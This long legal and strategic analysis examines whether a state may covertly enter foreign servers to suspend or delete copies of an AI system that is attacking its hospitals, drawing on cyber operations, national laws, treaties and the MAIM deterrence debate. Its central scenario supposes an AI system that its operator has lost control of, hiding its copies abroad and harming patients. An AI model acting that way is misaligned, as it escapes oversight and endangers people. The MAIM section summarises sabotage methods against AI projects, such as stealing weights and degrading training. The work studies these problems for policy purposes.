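Investigators can sometimes narrow the search by timing a machine's replies. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Measurements from several cities narrow the area further. But a machine can delay its replies, and if it is behind a tunnel, A may locate only the end of the tunnel.

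### Can the rule bind a state that does not know where it is?

Without a rule that permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, stated this basic rule in the *Lotus* case in 1927. The French steamer *Lotus* had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight Turks, and Turkey had prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Court allowed the prosecution, but it distinguished between applying a state's law to events abroad, which is often lawful, and enforcing that law abroad, which requires a rule that permits it.

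Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to arrest, search and seize. A may make it a crime to attack its hospitals from anywhere in the world, but it may not send police to B to arrest the customer. Under Rule 11 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which applies the same limit online, a state may enforce its law abroad only if international law specifically authorizes it or the foreign government consents.

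The *Lotus* judgment makes no exception for a state that does not know where it is acting. The International Law Commission's 1980 draft on force majeure would have excused a state if an unforeseen event made it materially impossible "to know that its conduct was not in conformity" with its obligation, but the final text of 2001 omits those words. Even the draft would hardly have helped state A, because an attacker hiding its servers is not an unforeseen event.

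The practical case for an exception is that a state cannot ask for permission when it does not know which state to ask. Without an exception, the law would give more protection to servers that are better hidden. That is a good reason for states to agree on an exception, but it does not show that they have.

Much depends on whether A knows that the servers are abroad. If a machine might be in A, entering it might be an ordinary domestic search. If A has ruled out its own territory, it knows that it is about to enter another state's territory, but not which state's. A can then argue that it could not ask for consent because it did not know which state to ask, but it cannot argue that it thought consent was unnecessary.

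### What investigators have done

The best-known example is Playpen, a site for child abuse images hidden behind Tor. In early 2015 the FBI seized its servers, kept the site running for about two weeks and sent malware to visitors' computers, according to the digital rights group EFF. The malware made each computer report its real internet address, so the FBI learned where a computer was only after entering it. The FBI had a single warrant for this, signed by a magistrate judge in Virginia.

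Motherboard's *FBI hacked over 8000 computers in 120 countries based on one warrant* took its figures from a court transcript. Silicon UK's *FBI ‘Hacked 8,700 Users’ In Tor Sting* attributes them to Colin Fieman, a public defender, and interprets him as saying that the site reached 120 countries, so users in any of them could have been hacked. The number of countries is therefore less certain than the number of computers. Only a little over 1,000 of the addresses belonged to suspected users in the United States, so most of the computers were probably abroad. IBTimes UK's *Playpen* reports that some were in Russia, China and Iran.

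The Playpen operation is good evidence that a government will enter computers without knowing where they are. It is weaker evidence that a government would delete anything on them, because the malware only collected identifying details.

American judges argued mainly about their own rules. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, magistrates could generally authorise searches only in their own district. Many courts held that the warrant was invalid outside Virginia, but appeals courts still admitted the evidence because the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith. Since 1 December 2016, Rule 41 has let magistrates authorise remote searches outside their district if someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location. The Justice Department, which proposed the change, said that the change did not purport to authorise searches in foreign countries, but that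 if a computer turned out to be abroad, the warrant would help to show that the search had been reasonable. That argument may answer a defendant's objection in an American court, but not a foreign government's complaint about its sovereignty.

Dutch police faced this problem in 2011, when they used a warrant from a Rotterdam court to look for the servers behind child abuse sites on Tor. One administrator had left his account without a password. The officers logged in, found that the server was in Nebraska and passed the address to the FBI.

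Since March 2019, Dutch police have had an explicit power to hack suspects' computers with a judge's approval. The government had told the Tweede Kamer (2016), the lower house of parliament, that existing seizure powers depended on a computer's physical location, although criminals could easily act from an unknown place. Under the government's approach, set out in a directive to prosecutors, police may enter a computer if they cannot reasonably establish its location. If they learn that it is in another country, they must seek that country's cooperation.

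Besides copying data, the power can be used to make data inaccessible, according to papers the government sent to the Tweede Kamer. Only a specially trained technical team may carry out the work, and it must first report on the risks, including damage to third parties, according to the decree's explanatory note in the Dutch government gazette (Staatscourant, 2019).

Belgium's approach is narrower. A provision translated in Eurojust's *Trans-Border Access to Stored Computer Data under Article 32* (2024) lets an investigating judge extend a search from one computer to connected systems elsewhere. If the data turn out to be outside Belgium, investigators may only copy them, and the justice ministry then informs the other state if it can reasonably identify that state. Hungary lets investigators use any data they can reach from a system in Hungary, wherever the data are, as long as they do not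 bypass the system's security. A would have to bypass that security, so the Hungarian rule would not cover the deletion even if a Hungarian court applied it.

These laws bind each country's own police and cannot take away another state's rights. In a 2019 letter to the Dutch House of Representatives, the government acknowledged that investigating across a border without permission has traditionally counted as a violation of sovereignty, and that countries differ on how this applies online.

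### What the treaties allow

Three treaties deal with cross-border evidence. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, is the most important of those in force.

| Treaty | Status | Reaching data abroad without the other state's permission | Deleting data abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | In force, 82 parties in June 2026 | Public data, or data that an authorised person agrees to disclose | Not covered |
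| Its Second Additional Protocol | Not in force, four ratifications of the five it needs | Some customer records, by asking foreign providers directly | Not covered |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Not in force, three ratifications of the 40 it needs | No provision | Not covered |

Article 32 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets a party read publicly available data wherever the data are stored. It also lets a party obtain private data "located in another Party" if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data consents. According to the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Note # 3 Transborder access to data (Article 32)* (2014), this second permission does not apply when the location is uncertain. A hosting company usually cannot give the consent either, because it only holds its customers' data. The Convention neither authorises nor forbids access in other situations, so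 each state has to judge for itself whether a search is legitimate.

The Second Additional Protocol does not fill this gap, though its preamble, in the text published by the UK government (2022), mentions evidence in "foreign, multiple or unknown jurisdictions". According to Eurojust, the drafters left out cross-border searches because the subject needed more time and because they feared that some states could not join a protocol that regulated it. By November 2026, 52 states had signed the Protocol and Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*.

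The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. It has 95 signatories, including the European Union but not the United States (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it, and Nicaragua's parliament approved it in early December 2026 (ABC Color, *Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua aprueba la Convención de la ONU*, 2026). The Convention creates a network of contact points that answer urgent requests at any hour, and it lets states ask each other to preserve data quickly (Diario Libre, *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito*, 2026). It has no equivalent of the Budapest Convention's Article 32, and under its own Article 5 it does not entitle a party to exercise jurisdiction in another state's territory.

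Both conventions require each party to let its authorities search computers and remove data from them or make it inaccessible, but only on its own territory. The UN text expressly counts a program as electronic data, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *UN Cybercrime Convention, Budapest Convention and Second Additional Protocol* (2025) explains, so this power could cover an AI system. If A found out that a copy was in B and both were parties, B would need to have such a power and could use it if its own law allowed, but A could not use it in B.

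### Four copies in four unidentified countries

Suppose four copies are attacking A's hospitals, each from behind an anonymity network. A has ruled out its own territory but cannot tell which countries the copies are in. A's operators have found a flaw that lets them into all four machines. Once inside, they can usually look up the region the cloud provider has recorded for the machine. They learn that three of the machines are in B, E and F, but find nothing that shows where the fourth is.

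The Dutch approach, to stop and turn to the host state once the server's location is known, protects host states only if A checks the location before it acts. A script that erases each copy on entry would finish before anyone had checked. If A does check first and then leaves the machines alone, the copies in B, E and F go on attacking while three governments decide what to do. A also risks warning whoever controls the copies. The rule works better if A may suspend a copy first but must then get the host's agreement before going further. Suspending a copy already goes beyond copying evidence, and F, if it shares the French view of sovereignty, would regard even the entry as a breach.

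Telling the host state afterwards, as Belgium does, works tolerably for copied files, because the host still has the originals and can object to their use. After a deletion, the host would learn of the operation too late to check whether A had the right machine. The notice could also go to the wrong government if the attacker had falsified the server's region. A government might hesitate to notify F, since it would be admitting to what F considers a violation.

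Good-faith mistake is the least fitting excuse for the entry, because A knew that all four machines were abroad, which is the fact that matters. The excuse would be more plausible if reliable evidence had indicated that a machine was in A or in a state that had already consented. Even then, A could not rely on the leniency for split-second mistakes in the use of force, because entering the machines would be a planned operation.

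The usual excuses are also harder to use. Without knowing which country hosts the servers, A cannot direct a countermeasure at a wrongdoer or claim that the host government is unwilling or unable to act. Necessity is still the best fit, but A cannot check whether its action would seriously impair an essential interest of the host country. It can reduce that risk by looking at what else runs on the machine and suspending only the copy of the AI system.

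The most defensible course is to combine parts of these approaches, though no state has adopted this as a rule. A would first make a reasonable effort to find the machines, so that it could not benefit from deliberately not looking. It would then suspend all four copies at once, check which regions they were in, notify B, E and F immediately, and offer each of them the key to its copy. For the remaining machine, A could publish enough technical detail for the host state to recognise it. F could still claim a breach, and A would then need to plead necessity.

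The machine that A cannot locate would stay suspended with nobody to take charge of it. When the customer stopped paying, the data centre would probably wipe the machine and rent it to someone else, so A's suspension could still lead to deletion.

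## What have states done, and what does silence mean?

A's lawyers would look for precedents. Several governments have disrupted computers in other countries, usually in secret and against criminals, terrorists or propagandists. They have rarely explained why they thought international law allowed it.

### Five known operations

The best-documented example is Operation Glowing Symphony, which the United States launched against Islamic State's media network in November 2016. According to CCDCOE's *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*, an American task force identified ten accounts and servers that the group used to manage its propaganda worldwide. The task force reportedly got in through phishing emails and aimed to take over an administrator's account. It copied data, deleted material and locked the group's staff out, then caused faults that looked like ordinary computer trouble. The group's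 files shared servers with civilians' data, so the planners had to show that they would hit only the group's files, according to *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (Yamaguchi 2025), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.

The hosting services were in about 35 countries, many of them American allies. The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies* reports that Secretary of State John Kerry and the heads of the CIA, the FBI and national intelligence thought that acting without telling the host countries would damage relations with them, while Defense Secretary Ash Carter, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Cyber Command feared that a warning would leak and ruin the operation. Germany was a particular concern, according to a press report in the National Security Archive's collection. The US government eventually notified about 15 countries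 and pursued targets in only five or six, weeks behind schedule, according to The Washington Times (2017). One former official asked how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without warning.

In November 2018, US Cyber Command took the Internet Research Agency offline on the day of the American midterm elections and during the vote count. The agency, a company in St Petersburg, had spread disinformation during the 2016 presidential campaign. American officials told the press about the operation three months later, and President Trump confirmed in 2020 that he had authorised it. A Russian news site linked to the company said that the attack had also wiped servers it rented in Sweden and Estonia. If so, the United States deleted data in two friendly countries to reach a Russian target. Mačák recounts in *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand* that Cyber Command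 also targeted individual Russian hackers before the elections to deter them from interfering.

In July 2019, the French gendarmerie acted against Retadup, a worm that used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The antivirus company Avast had found a flaw in the way the worm communicated with its control servers, most of which were in France. With a prosecutor's approval, the gendarmes substituted a server of their own. When an infected computer contacted it for instructions, the server sent a reply that made the worm delete itself. The operation cleaned more than 850,000 computers, mostly in Latin America.

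TrickBot was a criminal network of more than a million infected computers, which gangs used to spread ransomware. In September and October 2020 somebody sent the infected machines a false address for their control server, which cut them off from it. Officials told the *Washington Post* that Cyber Command was responsible and wanted to protect the coming election. Microsoft attacked the same network openly, with an American court order and help from companies abroad.

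In April 2020 Australia announced that its signals intelligence agency had disabled the infrastructure of foreign criminals who were using the pandemic to defraud Australians. Officials have since described operations against "bulletproof" hosting companies, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. In February 2025 Australia imposed sanctions on one of them, the Russian firm ZServers, which had hosted data stolen from the health insurer Medibank.

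| Operation | Did the acting state ask the host states? | What it said about the law |
|---|---|---|
| Glowing Symphony | It notified about 15, but it is unclear whether any consented | It claimed self-defence against Islamic State in Syria, but gave no public ground for acting in the other host countries |
| Internet Research Agency | No | Nothing specific |
| Retadup | The FBI helped with servers in the United States; there is no sign that France asked the countries where the infected computers were | It relied on French criminal procedure |
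| TrickBot | Unknown | Nothing specific |
| Australian operations | Unknown | An Australian statute lets the agency disrupt cybercrime abroad |

The Retadup and TrickBot operations come closest to A's first option, because they disabled a harmful program on machines whose owners had done nothing wrong. None of the five resembles shutting down a building with 4,000 customers, so they don't support A's second option.

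France's Retadup operation may have breached other states' sovereignty under France's own strict view, which it published less than two weeks after announcing the operation. Under that view, a state may breach another's sovereignty just by producing effects on its territory by digital means, and removing a program from a computer in Peru is such an effect. France could answer that the infected computers initiated contact with its server, and that nobody objects to having a worm removed.

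### Why governments avoid legal language

Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, examined eleven cyber incidents that took place after the first *Tallinn Manual*. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules, and found uneven interest in making the law more certain. Governments seldom said which rule of international law an attacker had broken. After hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures in 2014, for example, President Obama blamed North Korea and called the attack "cyber vandalism", a term with no meaning in international law.

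This vagueness has practical advantages. A government that responds with sanctions or by expelling diplomats needs no legal excuse, so it gains little by proving a breach. If it names a rule, its opponents can quote that rule against it when its own operations come to light.

Efrony and Shany also thought that a growing need for coordinated responses might make states more favourable to the Tallinn rules. Governments have since become much readier to discuss the law in general, as the growing number of national positions shows. Nakamura, in *越境サイバー侵害行動に対する国際法の適用をめぐる国家実行の評価*, uses these positions and agreed UN reports to work out which existing rules states want to apply to cross-border operations.

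Governments have changed less in how they justify particular operations. The United States and Britain have disclosed offensive operations abroad against states and hacker groups, according to Ichida (2026), but Delerue found no public defence of such an operation as a countermeasure. ComplexDiscovery notes in its report on the NATO allies that a written position is often the only public evidence of how a government interprets the law.

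### When silence counts

Under Conclusion 10 of the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying customary law, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law. The state must have been in a position to react, which means above all that it knew or must have known of the practice. The circumstances must also have called for a reaction, usually because the practice affected that state's rights or interests.

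Secrecy usually prevents both conditions from being met. The countries that Washington did not notify about Glowing Symphony could not protest at the time. A host that discovers missing files may blame a criminal, a rival company or a technical fault, and then has no reason to object to another government's conduct. Even when unnamed officials reveal an operation, the acting state may not have claimed any right to carry it out, so other governments have no legal claim to dispute. Secrecy also affects whether the operation itself counts as evidence, because practice must be known to other states before it can contribute to custom, according to the Commission's commentary.

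A state may still have good reasons to keep quiet. Under Israel's 2020 position, which Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, each state is free to decide whether to disclose who attacked it. But a secret response is of little use as a precedent.

The opposing argument is that repeated toleration should count toward customary law. Most of these operations became public. France announced the Retadup operation itself, Trump confirmed the one in St Petersburg, and researchers have had the Glowing Symphony documents since 2018. Dozens of governments have had years to object, and few have done so publicly. If states thought that every uninvited deletion breached their sovereignty, we would expect more protests. Supporters could add that customary law would hardly ever develop if it counted only conduct that governments announced and defended in legal terms.

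This argument has some force against a host that learned the facts and said nothing for years, but it gives weaker support for a general right. The notified hosts may have consented to Glowing Symphony, and a state that consents has not accepted that others may act without consent. Peru had little reason to protest against an operation that repaired its citizens' computers for free. Some governments may have complained privately. Many have also objected publicly in general terms, for example through the African Union's common position, and they should not have to repeat the objection after every press report.

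Supporters of a strict rule face the same difficulty when they rely on restraint. When the FBI removed malware that hackers linked to China had put on old home routers, it targeted only infected routers in the United States, according to Yamaguchi. The FBI was relying on an American warrant, which gives an ordinary domestic reason for stopping at the border, so its restraint does not necessarily show that the United States thought it had no right to touch routers abroad. In the *Lotus* case, France argued that states had seldom prosecuted foreign sailors for collisions on the high seas. The Court replied that this would show a custom only if states had held back because they felt bound to.

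A state can also lose its own rights by staying silent. French officers drew a map in 1907 that placed the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. Siam, now Thailand, received the map, asked for more copies and raised no objection for fifty years. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted the border on the map. Under Article 45 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state can similarly lose a claim by acquiescing in its lapse. If A deleted the copies, told B exactly what it had done and heard nothing for many years, B might be unable to complain later. Six hours of silence before the deletion does not have this effect.

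### Japan's active cyber defence laws

Japan has legislated openly for operations of this kind. On 16 May 2025 its parliament passed two laws that introduce what the government calls active cyber defence. Police may enter an attacking computer and neutralise it if this is urgently needed to prevent grave harm to life, health or property. They may also tell the computer's administrator to neutralise it.

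Japan's prime minister can order the armed forces to help counter an especially organised and planned attack from abroad. The attack must threaten important computer systems, the forces' special skills or information must be indispensable, and the commission that oversees the police must request or agree to their involvement. The forces have separate powers to protect their own systems and those of American troops in Japan.

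The government expects most targets to be abroad. Its procedure for them is in the Japanese National Security Council's *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), a guideline of 26 December 2025, and in the laws themselves:

1. The National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs, discusses a policy for responding. One policy will typically cover a whole campaign of attacks.
2. The police or the armed forces consult the foreign minister, who considers whether the measure complies with international law.
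3. They ask an independent oversight commission for approval. If there is no time, they may act first and notify it afterwards.
4. They enter the computer. They may use a security flaw to get in, delete malware, change passwords or even switch the device off, according to Báo Mới's *Nhật Bản sẵn sàng vô hiệu hóa nguồn phát động tấn công*.
5. They notify the computer's administrator, normally after the operation.
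6. The responsible ministers report to the National Security Council.

The foreign ministry could ask or inform the host government, but the guideline does not require anyone to do so. The duty to notify covers only the administrator, which in the hospital case might be the data centre or the customer who rented the chips. If A had laws like these, it could act in an emergency without the commission's prior approval. It would still need a policy from its council and a consultation with its foreign minister, so it would be wise to prepare both before an attack.

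### The grounds Japan has named

Japan does not rely on self-defence, because the laws deal with attacks too small to count as armed attacks. The government told parliament that it would take only the minimum police measures needed. It did not expect these measures to cause physical damage or a loss of the server's normal functions. The minister in charge, Masaaki Taira, said that international law permits such measures in certain circumstances.

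A Japanese government panel set out the possible legal grounds for cross-border measures in the Cabinet Secretariat's *サイバー安全保障分野での対応能力の向上に向けた提言* (2024). It thought that some measures would break no rule of international law. For the rest, it thought necessity would be easier to invoke than countermeasures, because Japan would not have to prove an earlier wrong by the host state. The Japanese government had already accepted necessity as a justification in its national position.

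Necessity has demanding conditions of its own, though. The government gave parliament the example of malware on household devices that has not attacked anything yet but regularly contacts a control server, so the attacker could strike at any moment. Yamaguchi thinks this could be an imminent peril. That seems generous, because the International Court of Justice required near certainty in the dispute over the Danube dams, and an attacker who can strike may not have decided to. The plea of necessity would be much stronger if the malware had already begun to shut down a power company.

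Yamaguchi also accepts that states with a strict view of sovereignty may regard entry alone as a breach. China objected before any operation had taken place. On 26 December 2025, the day the Council adopted its guideline, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China was "gravely concerned" about Japan's new cybersecurity strategy and called it a shift from defence to offence, according to CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Japan/Cyber Field* (2025). He said that Japan owed the world an explanation if it meant to use self-defence as a pretext for striking first (Zhou, *China voices firm opposition to Japan's 'active cyber defense' measures*, 2025). Lin misdescribed the ground Japan has named, but after his protest Japan could hardly argue that China had silently accepted the laws.

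### What Japan had done by late 2026

Japan's powers to neutralise servers took effect on 1 October 2026, and police will handle most cases. Powers to collect and analyse communications data, which would help to find the servers, follow in autumn 2027, according to *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始*, a Jiji news agency report. A senior government figure compared the new powers to the ability to strike enemy bases (TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026)). That comparison is hard to reconcile with the government's assurance that it is only doing police work.

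The first public request to use these powers came on 24 October, when the internet company GMO asked the government to trace and disable attackers' systems. GMO said that intruders had stolen customer data from its rented desktop service, that up to 26,739 servers might be affected, and that someone was demanding money. Some customers had reported unauthorised trades in their currency accounts. Mynavi News's *能動的サイバー防御とは* (2026) explains that a company's request does not trigger the powers, and that the government must also consider international law if the servers are abroad. On 26 October, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that the government would choose among all its options, including neutralisation.

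By mid-November the government did not appear to have announced any operation. That is weak evidence that none had taken place, because the government will not make the measures public, according to Jxck (2026), *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*, a software engineer's guide to the laws. The panel also expected Japan's operations to shape international law as state practice, but they can hardly do so if other governments never hear of them. For operations against foreign state bodies, Yamaguchi suggests a compromise in which Japan would publish its reasons, aims and legal assessment but not its methods.

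### Similar laws elsewhere

Other countries' laws differ on whether the host state must consent. Since 2021, Australian police have been able to get data disruption warrants, which let them alter or delete data to frustrate serious crimes. If they know the computer is in another country, they generally need the agreement of an official of that country. Australia's signals intelligence agency works under a different statute without that condition. In 2018 the US Congress authorised the military to disrupt systematic cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran "in foreign cyberspace", without requiring the host state's consent.

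Germany has been more cautious. Since 2021 its cybersecurity agency has been able to order large telecoms companies to send clean-up commands to infected devices. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, wants federal authorities to be able to disrupt attackers' systems, including abroad. The constitution makes this difficult because it leaves most police work to the federal states.

The Commission counts legislation as state practice, so these laws are better evidence than a leaked operation whose legal basis nobody has explained. But there are only a few of them, and Japan's requirement to consult the foreign minister implies that Japanese law allows some measures that would breach international law.

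### Action against AI systems in 2026

No government appears to have publicly defended or condemned disabling a dangerous AI system in another state in 2026. Iran defended its strikes on Amazon's data centres by claiming that the centres served its enemies' military, not that they ran a dangerous AI system. Australia complained to OpenAI about the Medicare intrusion but did not claim a right to act against the company's servers.

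The nearest opportunity so far for states to react to such action may be in Japan. On 15 November LB.ua's *Японія виявила близько тисячі серверів які могли використовувати для кібератак* (2026) reported that a Japanese-led investigation had found about a thousand servers that attackers had probably used for AI-aided attacks on websites in several countries. Most held AI tools, including a program for testing how to break into systems, and investigators were still tracking 600 to 700 of them. The report mentions no plan to neutralise any. These servers also differ from the copies in the hospital case, because people appear to have been using the AI tools to find weaknesses and steal configuration files. Still, if Japan disabled one in another country and said so, other governments would have an act to accept or protest against. Until a state openly takes such action, other governments' silence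 about action against AI systems is not evidence that they accept it.

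## How would the host state read the action, and could it escalate?

If A never explains the operation, B learns only what has happened in the data centre, and it may have to respond before it learns why.

### What the host can see in the first hours

After the deletion, B's government may notice nothing. One customer's programs have stopped, which the data centre's staff could take for a crash. Iranian engineers at Natanz reportedly looked for faulty parts while Stuxnet was wrecking their centrifuges. But if the staff find traces of a break-in, they would know that an outsider had controlled machines in a building that also serves the ambulance dispatchers, but not whether the outsider had left or what else it had planned. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a state may enter a foreign network purely to defend itself, but the same access would let it attack, so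 a government that finds the intruder tends to assume the worst.

B's officials would easily notice the shutdown but have trouble identifying its cause, because most outages are accidents. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the company had to tell the public that it was not a cyberattack. B's officials would probably assume that the shutdown was also an accident until they found an intruder in the cooling controls.

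After a missile strike, B knows within minutes that it has been attacked, and radar tracks or fragments may show who did it, but B does not know whether another missile is coming.

A's request for help could work for or against A. If B's officials connect it with the outage, they have a plausible explanation of the motive. But they also have a suspect, and might blame A even if the power failed by chance.

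### Sabotage of a rival, or the start of a war

One hostile reading is that A wanted to damage a competitor. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The rules stop Chinese companies from renting high-end chips in third countries and have reportedly slowed some Chinese AI models (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). Suppose A is the United States, B is a third country, and the customer who lost control of the system is a Chinese AI company that had rented its chips before the rules. If Washington deleted the copies, it would achieve through hacking what it already seeks through export controls. Beijing would have some reason to think the hospitals were a pretext.

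B might also think a war was starting. On 24 February 2022 hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. The European Union, Britain and the United States later blamed Russia. The attack also cut the remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany. Given this precedent, a government could reasonably put its armed forces on alert after an unexplained outage at a large data centre, especially since Iran showed in 2026 that such buildings are wartime targets.

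How B interprets the action probably depends more on its relations with A than on anything in the logs. Poland's calm response to the stray missile from Ukraine, a friendly state, suggests this.

### How governments have judged intrusions

Governments have inferred hostile intent from intrusions that disrupted nothing. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, was positioning itself inside American communications, energy, transport and water networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Britain's cyber agency joined the warning. China denied involvement.

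In October 2025 China made a similar accusation against the United States. Its Ministry of State Security said that the National Security Agency had broken into the centre that keeps China's standard time and had tried to prepare a way to disable it. Neither accusation proves what the intruders intended. But each government inferred a plan for sabotage from the intruders' access and choice of target, and B could do the same if it found A's operators near its ambulance dispatch.

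That inference is easier if a state's official list of critical infrastructure includes data centres, as Britain's does. China's 2021 regulations cover any network facility whose loss of function could seriously harm national security or people's livelihood, which could include a large data centre. The United States lists information technology among its 16 critical sectors but has no separate sector for data centres.

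Governments have responded to cyber intrusions more mildly than their statements would suggest. After Russian intelligence used SolarWinds software to enter American government networks, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats in April 2021, partly in response to other Russian conduct. Iran did not answer Stuxnet with military force. These cases suggest that an intrusion alone seldom leads to war, though the governments in each case had strong reasons to avoid one.

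### Would people want retaliation?

Experiments support this view. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing for their country to escalate after a cyber operation than after other attacks with similar effects. They call this a firebreak, a gap that stops a conflict from spreading. Schneider also reviewed war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 and found players similarly reluctant to answer cyberattacks with conventional force.

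Deaths make a cyber operation more likely to escalate. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel mock television reports of cyber and conventional attacks on critical infrastructure. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained the effect better than fear did.

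In the hospital case, these results favour the deletion, which kills nobody, and make the shutdown look much riskier, because one patient who dies waiting for an ambulance could change what B's public demands. The evidence is indirect, however, because respondents imagined attacks by enemies or terrorists, not by a state that said it was protecting patients, and answering a questionnaire carries none of the risks of starting a war. A would most like to know whether an explanation from the attacker would calm people, but neither experiment shows this.

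### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think that states should expect this kind of sabotage and plan around it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival become the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The others would be in danger whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it, so they would sabotage the project, and a government that knew this would hold back. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

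Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. Nobody can defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, they argue, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. They give an example of an escalation ladder, from the mildest action to the most severe:

1. Espionage against a developer's communications, devices and buildings.
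2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, degrading training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt sabotage, including cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and deleting code.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, meaning attacks on many data centres or threats to targets unrelated to AI.

A's deletion and its shutdown of the whole building are both on the third rung, although they differ greatly in law and in their effects on B's residents. The missile is on the fourth.

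The escalation ladder is supposed to let each side know how far the others are ready to go, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for something worse. Hendrycks and colleagues also want large data centres built far from cities, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. But they recommend some sabotage because the victim may take it for a normal training failure, which would limit the diplomatic damage but also prevent the victim from recognising the attack as a warning to stop.

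### The objections and the reply

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states would behave as the theory of mutual sabotage predicts. AI improves gradually, so a rival has no obvious moment to act, as it would with a nuclear launch. States may also be unable to tell how capable a rival's system is or who carried out an attack. Governments also regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as unacceptable.

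Their most serious objection is that China might not dare to sabotage an American project, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The review's wording was more general, reserving nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include major non-nuclear attacks on civilians or infrastructure. Deleting a few programs would hardly qualify, but a blackout that killed people might, and China could not be sure which attacks the US would count.

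MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis that does not claim to speak for the institute, focuses on whether sabotage would work. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restore an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which only slowed the work. He concedes that the sample is small. If sabotage can only delay a project, he argues, a state that wants to deter its rival will have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which is far more likely to start a war.

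He also says the argument for inspections is circular. Governments are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when the threat should apply. He would set the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the dangers critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that poor visibility and fear would push states towards rash attacks anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder with inspections would make those attacks less likely. They name fully automated AI research as a red line and expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without exact red lines, and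 that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the prospect of sabotage discourages a developer whoever might carry it out. Where talks have failed, they say, a rival can learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line.

The point about the race is persuasive, but the one about attribution overlooks how the sabotaged government will react. It will look for a culprit, and if it picks the wrong one, it may retaliate against a country that did nothing. Sabotage also works as a message only if the victim knows who sent it and what it was about, and the victim can learn neither from an unexplained outage.

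Hendrycks and Khoja also describe the threat of sabotage as self-defence, because "pursuing total dominance through ASI is unilateral and coercive". Legally, this claim fails under every view of when self-defence may begin except the one that permits preventive force, which the Security Council condemned after Israel bombed Osirak. They expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. That may happen, but a host state in 2026 would judge an attack by current rules.

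The theory is also of little use to B. It assumes two powers that watch each other, while B only hosts a data centre where foreigners rent chips. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on every rung of the escalation ladder, one of them could sabotage the other's project on B's territory, and B would have had no part in the agreement.

### How the deletion could escalate

Suppose A deletes the copies and tells nobody. The table shows one plausible course of events and what A could do at each stage to change B's choice.

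| Stage | What B does if A stays silent | What could change B's choice |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The customer complains, and the company looks for a fault | A message that names the machines and says that A has touched nothing else. B can then check those machines first |
| First day | Technicians find the break-in. B puts its government networks on alert and suspects a hostile power | Logs of the hospital attacks, which B can compare with the company's own records |
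| First week | B traces the intrusion to A, accuses it publicly and expels diplomats | An admission, an offer to pay the company's costs, and a preserved copy of the system if A kept one |
| After that | B's operators enter A's networks to find out what else A has planned. A takes this for a new attack | A promise not to act again without calling an agreed contact point first |

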